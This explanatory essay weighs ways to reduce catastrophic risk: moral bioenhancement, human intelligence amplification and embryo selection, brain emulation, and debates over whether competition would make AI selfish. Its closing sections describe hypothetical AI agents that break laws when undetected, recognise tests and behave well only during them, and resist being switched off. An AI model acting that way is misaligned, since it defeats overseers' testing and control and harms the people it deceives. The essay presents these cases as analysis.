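Transcranial direct current stimulation sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp to make the brain cells underneath more or less active. Choy, Raine and Hamilton (2018), in *Stimulation of the Prefrontal Cortex Reduces Intentions to Commit Aggression*, applied it to a region behind the forehead that helps to control impulses. They gave 39 adults one real session and 42 others a sham session. The next day, both groups read stories about a physical and a sexual assault and rated how likely they would be to do the same. Those who had received the real session gave lower ratings. They also judged the acts more wrong, and this change in judgement accounted for 31 per cent of the effect on their stated intentions.

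After the stories, the participants did a task that measured aggressive behaviour directly, and the two groups scored about the same, as the review *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior* points out. Adrian Raine, one of the researchers, told Newswise that the technique was "not the magic bullet that's going to wipe away aggression and crime".

Repeated stimulation has had mixed results. Choy, Tan and Wong (2023), in *The Effect of Multi-Session Prefrontal Cortical Stimulation on Aggression*, gave 88 adults three daily sessions of real or sham current. The participants then played a game in which they could steal points from an opponent without gaining anything themselves. Real stimulation had no overall effect, although men who received it stole less. Choy, Tan and Wong also describe two earlier studies of prisoners and forensic patients in which repeated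 stimulation reduced aggression, though one relied on the prisoners' own reports.

The most recent trial, *Targeting aggression with prefrontal high-definition transcranial direct current stimulation* (Lasogga, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2026), gave 41 men one session of real or sham stimulation before a contest in which they could punish an opponent. The men who received real stimulation were no less aggressive overall, but they reacted less to provocation. Each step up in the opponent's aggression raised their punishments by 0.20 points, compared with 0.31 in the sham group. In some earlier studies that Lasogga and colleagues cite, stimulating a nearby region made healthy people more aggressive.

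### From the laboratory to a catastrophe

Most of these experiments concern reactive aggression, not the planned, proactive aggression that a catastrophe would probably require. However, Choy, Tan and Wong mention one study in which stimulation reduced proactive aggression in men but not in women. Reducing aggression in a laboratory game is also very far from influencing a determined terrorist.

The effects may also be short-lived. Researchers usually measured them within hours or a day of a single dose or session, whereas protection against catastrophe would have to last for years. In the sertraline trial, most of the men dropped out even though staff paid them for every visit.

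People who want to cause a catastrophe would have even less reason to take part. Suppose a treatment made everyone who took it harmless. If 90 per cent of the people able to cause a catastrophe took it, but only 20 per cent of those who would otherwise attack did, the number of attackers would fall by only 20 per cent.

Nobody could test such a treatment directly, because the events it is meant to prevent are too rare. Suppose untreated people each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and researchers wanted to detect a halving of that chance in a one-year trial. By the usual statistical standards, they would need more than nine million participants, all with the means of mass destruction, and should expect about 70 catastrophes. Researchers will therefore always have to rely on indirect measures such as games, questionnaires and ordinary crimes.

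Even with a proven treatment, the risk could rise if dangerous technology spread fast enough. In the many-hands formula, a thousand untreated capable people, each with a p of 1 in 100,000, create a yearly risk of 1 per cent. If a treatment halved p while N, the number of capable people, grew a hundredfold, the risk would rise to 39 per cent.

While the risk is small, it is roughly N × p, so halving p cancels one doubling of N. If the number of capable people doubled every five years, the risk would be back to its original level five years after the treatment halved it. N would take another 28 years to reach a hundred times its starting value, an increase of between six and seven doublings. To cancel the whole increase, the treatment would have to prevent 99 per cent of attacks.

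Keeping N small has drawbacks too, since it means restricting knowledge, materials or machines that many people could use for good, but it would work even on people who refused treatment. Moral bioenhancement looks more promising for ordinary selfishness, because a small change in millions of cooperative people might help governments agree on climate policy. But the treatment would have to increase concern for foreigners and future generations, which oxytocin does not reliably do.

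### Could treatment make moral judgement worse?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* that trying to greatly improve moral motivation by biomedical means would almost inevitably make people morally worse. He accepts that a treatment could in principle give everyone the outlook of a committed environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, but he thinks no pill is likely to produce better judgements directly. A pill would instead strengthen one part of moral thinking, such as empathy, and strengthening one part too much could distort moral thinking as a whole.

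Harris similarly doubted that any treatment could make people averse only to wicked things and not to good ones, and he feared that it might weaken family ties. Persson and Savulescu reply that some weakening would be welcome, because strong family ties can lead to nepotism. They want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice together, so that people would still feel anger at wrongdoing but only in proportion to the offence. They admit that moral bioenhancement has risks, but add that the cognitive enhancement Harris favours does too.

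The experiments support Agar's concern, at least for existing drugs. Citalopram made people more reluctant to do harm but less willing to punish unfairness, so it seems to have strengthened one of Persson and Savulescu's two moral dispositions and somewhat weakened the other. *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* reports that propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, made people less willing to accept harm for a better overall result. The 40 participants judged only hypothetical cases. Still, greater reluctance to kill could be disastrous if a guard had to shoot someone about to set off a doomsday machine, though it could save the world if an officer were ordered to launch nuclear missiles. Agar's "almost inevitable" goes further than the evidence, because these were small effects of drugs that nobody designed to change moral dispositions. A better treatment might combine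 several changes, but nobody has yet shown that a treatment can do this.

Harris also thinks biological treatment is unnecessary. He argues that education and reasoning have already reduced virulent racism to a minority of the world's people. Persson and Savulescu answer that people can know racism is false and still have xenophobic reactions, which may turn violent when resources run short, as in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They say that no form of cognitive enhancement works as well as biological treatment for some impulses, and they cite hormone treatment that lowers the sex drive of paedophiles. This treatment is effective but crude, since they concede that it also deprives these men of sexual pleasure.

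### Freedom, compulsion and who decides

Harris argues that human freedom lies in being able to know what is good and still not do it, and he fears that moral bioenhancement would remove that ability. Persson and Savulescu reply that treated people would still act for reasons, and would find it impossible to do wrong only in the sense that a thoroughly decent person already does.

No treatment tested so far comes close to removing the freedom to do wrong. Of the 319 men assigned to sertraline, 72 committed another violent offence within a year. Harris's objection applies to much stronger treatments, but only such treatments could protect the world from a single determined attacker. A treatment that leaves people a real chance of choosing mass murder doesn't remove the danger when millions have the means to commit it. Anyone who defends a treatment that leaves almost no such chance must accept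 Persson and Savulescu's view that people can be free even if they can't bring themselves to do wrong.

Harris's worry about bypassing people's reasoning does apply to brain stimulation. The participants who judged assault more harshly after receiving an electric current may well have judged better, but they had been given no new argument for doing so.

Forcing treatment on people who refuse it would require an authority that could find everyone with dangerous abilities, treat them repeatedly and check that the treatment was working. A state with that much control could probably watch the same people closely enough to stop most attacks without treating them. A permanent genetic change before birth would need less supervision, but the child could not consent, and it would not change today's adults.

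Narrower schemes would need less coercion. Raine has suggested offering brain stimulation to first-time offenders. If a treatment proved safe and effective, laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses could require it of their staff, and anyone who refused would be free to work elsewhere. This requirement would cover a small group that already has the means of destruction, but not anyone who acquired those means outside the laboratory.

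Any compulsory scheme would also need someone to decide what counts as an improvement. Moral theories differ on whether it is right to refuse to kill one person to save five. A government preparing for war might value loyalty to one's own side above concern for foreigners. An unjust ruler might welcome a drug that made citizens kinder and less willing to reject an unfair offer.

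## Would smarter humans, or copies of human minds, lower the risk?

Nobody yet has a treatment that would make enhanced people reliably kinder. Some people who fear AI still want to enhance human intelligence, because a smarter human would at least start from human values, which a machine might lack. On this view, a mind that inherited our rivalry and recklessness would also inherit our concern for other people.

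Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that human intelligence amplification would probably lower the existential risk from AI. He works on such amplification, and by it he means gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. Part of his confidence comes from the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky hopes that if people can delay AGI for a while, much smarter humans could use the time to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that are safe for people.

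Benson-Tilsen assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless someone solved alignment first, and that alignment is extremely hard. Readers who think AGI is less dangerous will see less benefit in his proposal.

### Good outcomes need more ideas

Benson-Tilsen's main argument is that good outcomes require more precise knowledge than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do afterwards. He thinks it is also much easier to build an AI that does great damage than one that benefits humanity. People who want a good outcome are therefore the ones held back by a shortage of ideas, so extra brainpower should help them most. They also get fewer attempts. Researchers can keep trying to build AGI until they succeed, but if the first AGI kills everyone, nobody can learn from the mistake, so a good outcome would depend on thinking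 ahead.

Persson and Savulescu, who started from the same asymmetry, feared that greater ability would make more people capable of mass destruction, which takes relatively little ability. Benson-Tilsen expects it to make more people capable of preventing mass destruction, which takes much more. Each could be right about a different technology, depending on how many people fall just short of the ability needed to cause or prevent harm with it. Benson-Tilsen's argument is an awkward fit for advanced AI, because building it has taken decades of difficult research, which smarter people would speed up.

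Benson-Tilsen also wants amplification to be widely available. If only a few people had it, they could escape everyone else's control. Wide access would also make the majority who don't want anyone to build dangerous AI better at stopping the minority who do. It would mean not choosing recipients for their good character, but he considers such selection largely infeasible and ethically fraught anyway.

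He adds that millions of geniuses could cure diseases and create wealth, so people would have less reason to risk building AGI. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger of their work, although he admits that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also offers an argument that he jokingly calls a proof. He argues that making people less intelligent would not lower existential risk, and that our present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

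The reasoning comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which offers a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is already in place. In one study the paper cites, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 6 per cent wanted the cheaper service. Yet 58 per cent of the customers with the less reliable service preferred to keep it.

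The test applies to people who think that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering it would also be bad. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present value is a local optimum, meaning it is better than any nearby value. Few values are local optima, so that person needs to explain why this one is.

Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a human trait as it is. Evolution has probably set the size of the human heart close to the best value for the human body. Bostrom and Ord deny that the same is true of intelligence, because modern life demands far more abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did, and a larger brain's need for energy matters less now that food is plentiful. Opponents of enhancement could also object to the expense and disruption of changing, as Americans do when they decline to adopt the metric system. Bostrom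 and Ord reply that society would bear these only once, while the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent.

Their test is less persuasive for AI risk alone. Someone could consistently hold that a less intelligent humanity would be safer from AI because it would take longer to build AI. That person could still oppose lowering intelligence because of its effects on medicine and everything else, without being biased towards the status quo. Benson-Tilsen's first line rules out this position without arguing against it.

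He raises another objection himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Whatever ability society has to restrain dangerous technology is adapted to present conditions, so a rapid change could disrupt it. Bostrom and Ord's answer that permanent benefits can outweigh one-off harms fails if the harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

An increase of 50 IQ points is also a very large change. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for such changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum.

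To deal with the drawbacks of changing, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that scientists offset the damage with a permanent genetic enhancement. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will gradually become more intelligent than they ever were. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, and Bostrom and Ord infer that the enhancement would have been good without the poison too. The example is convincing for a modest, gradual gain in intelligence, but it doesn't cover a sudden gain during a race to build AI. Clarke (2016) also argues that critics can meet the burden of proof the test places on them in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

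### How smarter people could raise the risk

In the second essay, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of that amplification might make things worse. He doesn't believe all of them, but says that some give him "real pause".

The most serious concern is that making humans smarter would speed up AI research more than it would speed up regulation. Greater intelligence would help more with work that depends on difficult ideas, as AI research does, than with work that depends on time, money or persuasion. Regulation mostly needs people to explain the danger, come to terms with it and negotiate, and most of those people are already alive and would not be enhanced.

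Amplification could change whether limits on AI arrive in time. Suppose researchers need 20 years to build a dangerous AI system, and governments need 15 to agree on effective limits. Producing ideas takes up 80 per cent of the researchers' time but only 20 per cent of the governments'. If amplification doubles the speed at which people produce ideas, the researchers finish in 12 years and the governments in 13.5, so the limits arrive eighteen months too late instead of five years early.

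Alignment research might fall behind for similar reasons. Benson-Tilsen thinks that ordinary AI research offers many experiments that people can run in parallel, whereas alignment research often requires one person to understand all the known obstacles before making any progress. Alignment research may also depend more on patience and humility, which IQ tests do not measure. If alignment is already on course to be solved too late, speeding up both fields equally wouldn't help, because powerful AI would arrive sooner and alignment would still be unsolved.

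Amplification could also favour the kind of AI research that is hardest to police. Governments can detect a huge training run by its data centre, chips and electricity use. Theoretical work on an ordinary computer would be much harder to detect, and Benson-Tilsen expects very intelligent people to accelerate that work most.

Raising intelligence could also cause value drift, a gradual movement away from a person's original values. The method used might directly alter what people care about. Even if it didn't, parents and teachers might not know how to pass on their ethics to children whose intelligence was far outside the normal range, and those children might become overconfident because nobody around them could correct them. The first people to use a controversial technology might also be unusually reckless, or raise their children to be.

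Benson-Tilsen compares people who gain intelligence without wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A commenter on the essay points out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is weak evidence, since many of them may have considered the risk and judged it small, but it suggests that a high IQ alone won't lead people to share Benson-Tilsen's priorities.

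He replies to many of these worries by saying that the problems they describe would take more brainpower to solve. If society steers clever people into dangerous research, for example, somebody has to work out how to change that. But he could say the same about almost any harm that amplification might do, and his reply is reassuring only if the solutions arrive before the harm does.

### Embryo selection in 2026

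Benson-Tilsen thinks the most feasible way to greatly raise intelligence is reprogenetics, which lets parents make genetic choices about their future children. The version already on sale is embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, tests a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, and nobody edits its DNA. The American company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about intelligence alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

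The average gain in IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos is roughly

15 × √(R²/2) × eₙ.

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can predict through the child's own genes, and geneticists halve it because siblings have half as much genetic variation among them as the whole population. The last term, eₙ, is the average distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve to the highest of n random draws from it. For ten embryos, it is about 1.54.

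*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, takes its value for R² from a 2022 study of siblings. That study implied that even an ideal score built from common genetic variants would predict about 14 per cent of the variation in IQ. The best score at the time predicted 4.9 per cent. The formula gives these average gains:

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if R² is 4.9 per cent | Gain if R² is 14 per cent |
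|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 4.4 points | 7.4 points |

The analysis simulated 100,000 families and got the same 6 points for ten embryos. For comparison, a person's score typically changes by 8 points when they retake an IQ test a month later.

Companies advertise larger numbers. Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the average gap between the highest and lowest scores, parents who chose the best embryo would gain about 7 points on average over parents who picked at random. That is slightly above the supposed ceiling of 6 points, but the ceiling may be too low. Short intelligence tests contain a lot of random error, which makes genes look less predictive than they are. If error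 made up 40 per cent of the variation in test scores, the ceiling for underlying ability would be nearly 8 points.

The accuracy of polygenic scores among unrelated people can also mislead parents choosing between embryos. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that scores predict up to 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. But part of that accuracy comes from differences between families, such as the homes children grow up in, which can't help a couple choose between their own embryos.

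In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls polygenic embryo screening unproven even for disease and says clinics should not offer it. It considers selecting for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. It also warns that many rounds of fertility treatment produce too few embryos for a ranking to make much difference, and that some patients have only one. Live Science (2026) adds that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products.

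So embryo selection can't yet produce anything like the people Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Even choosing among 1,000 embryos would add only about 13 points if R² were 14 per cent. Larger gains would require methods such as making eggs from stem cells, selecting whole chromosomes or editing embryos repeatedly. One commenter on his second essay thinks investing $200 million to $1 billion might make strong methods technically possible within five to ten years. Another guesses that even gains of 20 or 30 points are about fifty years away, because researchers would first want to watch a slightly modified generation grow up.

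The children would then need 20 to 25 years from birth to become researchers, according to a commenter on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's post asking for more funding. If AGI arrives within 15 years, the children will be too late. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be very confident of such an early date, and that people who win a pause in AI development will still need a way out of it. Brain implants or drugs for adults might also work sooner. He estimates that having the new researchers in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by about a percentage point.

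That estimate depends heavily on how soon AGI comes. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same every year until the enhanced researchers arrive, and they then end the danger. At 2 per cent a year, their arriving ten years earlier would prevent a catastrophe in about 8 per cent of possible futures. At 10 per cent a year, the figure is only about 1 per cent, because in nearly all the other futures the catastrophe would already have happened. People who fear AI most therefore have the least reason to favour the proposal, unless they also expect a long pause.

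### Copying a human mind

Whole brain emulation is the clearest case of inheriting human traits, because the copy would begin with the original person's memories, loyalties, temper and ambitions. It is still a long way off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each cell behaves.

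In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes "augmentation", which starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives and makes it more intelligent. Engineers would then not have to specify human values in code. But human motives evolved in brains of ordinary ability, and Bostrom warns that they might not survive a very large change. A person who thought a thousand times faster, or who could edit their own feelings, might end up with quite different values. Bostrom also worries that research on brain emulation could first produce an AI that uses some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's character.

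The choice of whose mind to copy would matter enormously, because software is easy to copy. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse great power. If a million different people had that power, about 100 would misuse it. If a million identical copies of one randomly chosen person had it, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them would misuse it, and otherwise none would. This would hold at least until the copies' experiences made them diverge.

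Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition could favour groups of related copies that act almost as one being. Copies with the same values could trust one another far more than human colleagues can. Each might even accept deletion to further the group's aims, since other copies would carry on. Such a group would have little internal rivalry, which is one source of human destructiveness. But it would also lack a safeguard, because a tyrant's human soldiers and officials may refuse his orders, and he would have much less to fear from copies of himself.

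In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg think brain emulation would probably be safer if it arrived early, because slower computers would run fewer and slower copies of human minds and give society more time to adjust. If they are right, the danger has grown since 2014, because computers have become much faster and emulation has not arrived.

Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the risk to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their machines, but if computing power is easy to steal, an attacker could seize machines and fill them with copies, which might destabilise relations between states. They tentatively favour open research, but accept that publishing the software could be more dangerous if nobody can make computers secure.

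### Does power corrupt?

Enhanced people and emulations might begin with decent motives and lose them once they had power over everyone else. Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation for this in *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2007). A young challenger who sincerely believes he would rule for the good of the tribe is more convincing than one who is lying. Once he is in charge, however, he will leave more descendants if he takes extra food and mates and favours his relatives. Natural selection could therefore have produced people who are sincerely idealistic before they gain power and selfish afterwards.

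If Yudkowsky is right, interviewing candidates for enhancement would be of limited use, because the candidates themselves wouldn't know what they would do.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of power directly in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They had participants play games for real money in which a leader alone decided what everyone received. Leaders could benefit the whole group or choose options that paid them more but reduced the group's total earnings. In an experiment with 478 participants, giving leaders more followers or more freedom to choose made them more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

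A further experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Leaders who had both a lot of power and naturally high testosterone were the most corrupt. People who scored as more honest on a personality measure made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

The finding about honesty fits Yudkowsky's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that temptation wears people down. The researchers assigned power experimentally but only measured testosterone, so the effect of power is much better established than the role of testosterone. The leaders also had far less power than someone ruling a planet would, since they were only dividing modest sums among a few strangers.

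Other research suggests that power does not change everyone in the same direction. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people who did not see being moral as central to their identity, but with less among those who did. Careful selection might therefore help after all, although nobody has tested whether such people would remain unselfish with power no human has ever had.

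Emulations would allow a safeguard that is not available with biological humans. Developers could place a copy in a simulated world, let it believe it had gained great power, and watch what it did before giving it any real power. This would raise serious moral questions about deceiving and resetting a mind that may be conscious, and a copy that was intelligent enough might guess that it was being tested.

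### Conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people

Even if enhancement corrupted nobody, it could cause a catastrophe by dividing humanity into groups that feared each other. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predict in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) that "posthumans" would probably see ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might strike first to protect themselves. Because of this potential for genocide, they call for a treaty banning human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights depend on a nature that all humans share, so people who changed that nature might claim greater rights than everyone else.

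Bostrom replies in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that enhancement would probably not produce two separate species. People would have different enhancements to different degrees, and their abilities would overlap with those of unenhanced people. He adds that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already band together and enslave the shortest 10 per cent. They don't, which suggests that a well-organised society can hold together even if it includes many groups that could destroy the rest.

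Height is a weak comparison, because tall people rarely think of themselves as a group. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's funding post gives a more worrying example, in which Bulgaria embraces genetic enhancement while Romania bans it. The division would follow an existing border, with an army on each side, and the commenter expects Bulgarians to treat Romanians as people have usually treated those they considered genetically inferior. Benson-Tilsen answers that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class, especially if the technology were cheap and available everywhere. It is currently neither cheap nor available everywhere, and D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't.

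Bostrom's point about overlap holds for anything parents can buy today. If embryo selection raised average IQ by 6 points, a randomly chosen unselected person would still outscore a randomly chosen selected one about 39 per cent of the time. With a 50-point gain, that would fall to less than 1 per cent. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would not overlap with any human in speed. The fear that enhancement would create two separate groups is therefore far more plausible for the strong methods Benson-Tilsen wants than for today's embryo selection.

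A treaty like the one Annas and colleagues propose might prevent the division, but only if nearly every state obeyed it. Benson-Tilsen points out that governments willing to defy international pressure against enhancement would probably defy limits on AI too. A partial ban could then leave the most intelligent people under the governments least willing to accept restraint.

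## Would an AI that never evolved want to dominate?

A child with an edited genome would start with the dispositions that natural selection gave the rest of us, and so would an emulated human brain. An AI system did not evolve, and some scientists think this is a good reason not to expect it to seek power.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among violent primates, intelligence helped an individual rise in rank and leave more offspring. But they argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Organisms evolved a survival instinct through natural selection. AI never went through natural selection, so it didn't need that instinct, and its intelligence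 can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun support this with the example of Asian elephants. Females cooperate closely and have no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain the difference in behaviour, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. Steven Pinker made a similar point about people in an interview with Big Think. He said that those who fear power-hungry machines project an "alpha male's psychology" onto intelligence, and he gave women as an example of highly intelligent beings who tend not to want to subjugate everyone else.

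These examples show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, as the orthogonality thesis implies. But women and female elephants are also products of natural selection, so neither example shows what a mind that never evolved would do. Pinker also assumes that AI will not try to subjugate people unless someone programs it to, and he expects designers to add safeguards, as carmakers added airbags. However, developers do not write the goals of today's leading systems into their code. They train the systems on human writing, which may pass on some of our ambition, and then reward them for good performance, without choosing every goal that results.

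The objection also doesn't rebut the amplification claim. Zador and LeCun expect armies to use AI as a weapon. They add that people would still be giving the orders, so "we will have only ourselves to blame" if the worst happened.

### Natural selection among AI systems

AI may still go through natural selection in future. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will subject AI systems to it and that the most successful systems will probably be selfish. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified, none of which mentions genes:

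1. Individuals differ in their traits.
2. Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems differ because companies, armies and private users adapt them to their own purposes. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, and copy their rivals. Some systems spread faster than others because more people adopt them. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft's replacement for it is built on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread without anything resembling biological reproduction.

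Hendrycks then imagines firms that give their AI agents different rules. One firm's agent must never break the law, while another's must only avoid getting caught. The second agent will do better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable, because it has options the first lacks. Other firms then copy the looser rule. Armies face similar pressure, since a government that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that does not. People would also stop checking systems that had gone months or years without needing correction.

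Even a small advantage would be enough for agents that follow the looser rule to become the majority. Suppose they start as 1 per cent of agents, and users copy them 10 per cent more often than the rest in each generation. The ratio of looser to stricter agents then grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, and the looser agents are in the majority after 49 generations. In humans, that would take more than a thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could eventually pass in minutes.

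Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe how such agents behave, whatever their intentions. A male lion that kills another male's cubs knows nothing about genetics, but he can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread. Similarly, an AI system that a business could not easily do without would outlast one that was easy to shut down, even if neither wanted to survive.

Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that people would benefit from it. Animals help others who may return the favour, and a far more capable AI might gain little from our help. Natural selection can also favour helping relatives, if they are closely enough related for the benefit to them to outweigh the helper's loss, but we are not related to AI at all. Groups whose members cooperate can defeat other groups, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. All these mechanisms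 could lead AI systems to help one another without helping us.

Selfishness in this broad sense isn't necessarily dangerous. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often behaves selfishly, because it spreads at that person's expense. A cash machine that replaced a bank clerk was selfish in the same sense, but it didn't seek power. To predict more dangerous behavior, we need to know which traits help an AI system spread, and that depends on who chooses between systems and what they want.

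### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, but when people choose, the result depends on their preferences.

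Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, they thought AI systems clearly qualified, because people decided which systems to develop, release and withdraw. This becomes less true as developers hand more of the work of building and testing new systems to AI. Boudry and Friederich add that engineers borrow ideas from any competitor and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

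In the example of the two rules, people could reverse the trend by withdrawing enough of the looser agents. If they removed a fraction d of them in each generation, the ratio of looser to stricter agents would change each time by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − d).

The looser agents would become rarer if d were above about 9 per cent. If d were 20 per cent, their share would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50,000 over 49 generations.

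Hendrycks expects competition to weaken such controls. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became much safer. Passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) extends the argument to hostile states, which might want killer robots but not ones that could turn on their makers.

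The comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring. Passengers have a strong reason to choose a safe airline because they die in plane crashes, but a firm might welcome an AI agent that quietly defrauded strangers. People harmed by someone else's AI have to rely on the law for protection, and Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. AI has so many uses that regulators would struggle to list all the ways it could fail. Even its designers do not fully understand how it works, just as breeders did not understand heredity when they produced some potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

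Deliberate choice has not always protected safety in AI. Hendrycks gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, in which a system learns its own methods from data. They voluntarily gave up the older programs' transparency for better performance.

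Controlling reproduction does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and Boudry and Friederich warn that an army could select AI systems for lethality.

They also concede that Hendrycks would be right about AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for resources such as money and computing power. After many generations, such systems might seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. People could let this happen by mistake or arrange it on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined an army that walls in millions of robots and lets them fight for control of the factory that makes more of them. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, similarly denies that machines have human drives but accepts that an AI system could develop a tendency to preserve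 itself if it modified its own code to compete for resources.

Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind competition. That would remove the Darwinian reason to expect selfishness, but it would not give people any influence over the plan.

### Selecting for docile behaviour

Breeders can select only for traits they can detect. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during American regulators' tests and let emissions rise again on the road. Hendrycks fears that an AI system could learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. If the looser agents in the example did this, testers would remove none of them, d would be zero, and the agents would spread as fast as if nobody were testing.

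Human societies may have had the same problem. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that people have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people often restrain themselves when they might face punishment. This fits Wrangham's view that executing bullies weakened people's tempers but not their capacity for planned violence. Someone who plans an attack can wait until nobody is watching, so planned violence is easier to hide than a bad temper.

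Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI system must already have selfish motives to conceal them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also know of no good reason to expect each generation to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and selecting against the change, as a Darwinian explanation would require.

Their reply covers only deliberate deception, but a trait can escape detection without anyone hiding it. Some viruses, for example, get past the body's defences by changing their surface proteins, although they have no intentions. If training happened to produce a few agents that behaved well on the kinds of tasks testers use and badly on others, testing would not remove them. Selfish behaviour could also arise without selection, because an agent may find power useful for its existing goals.

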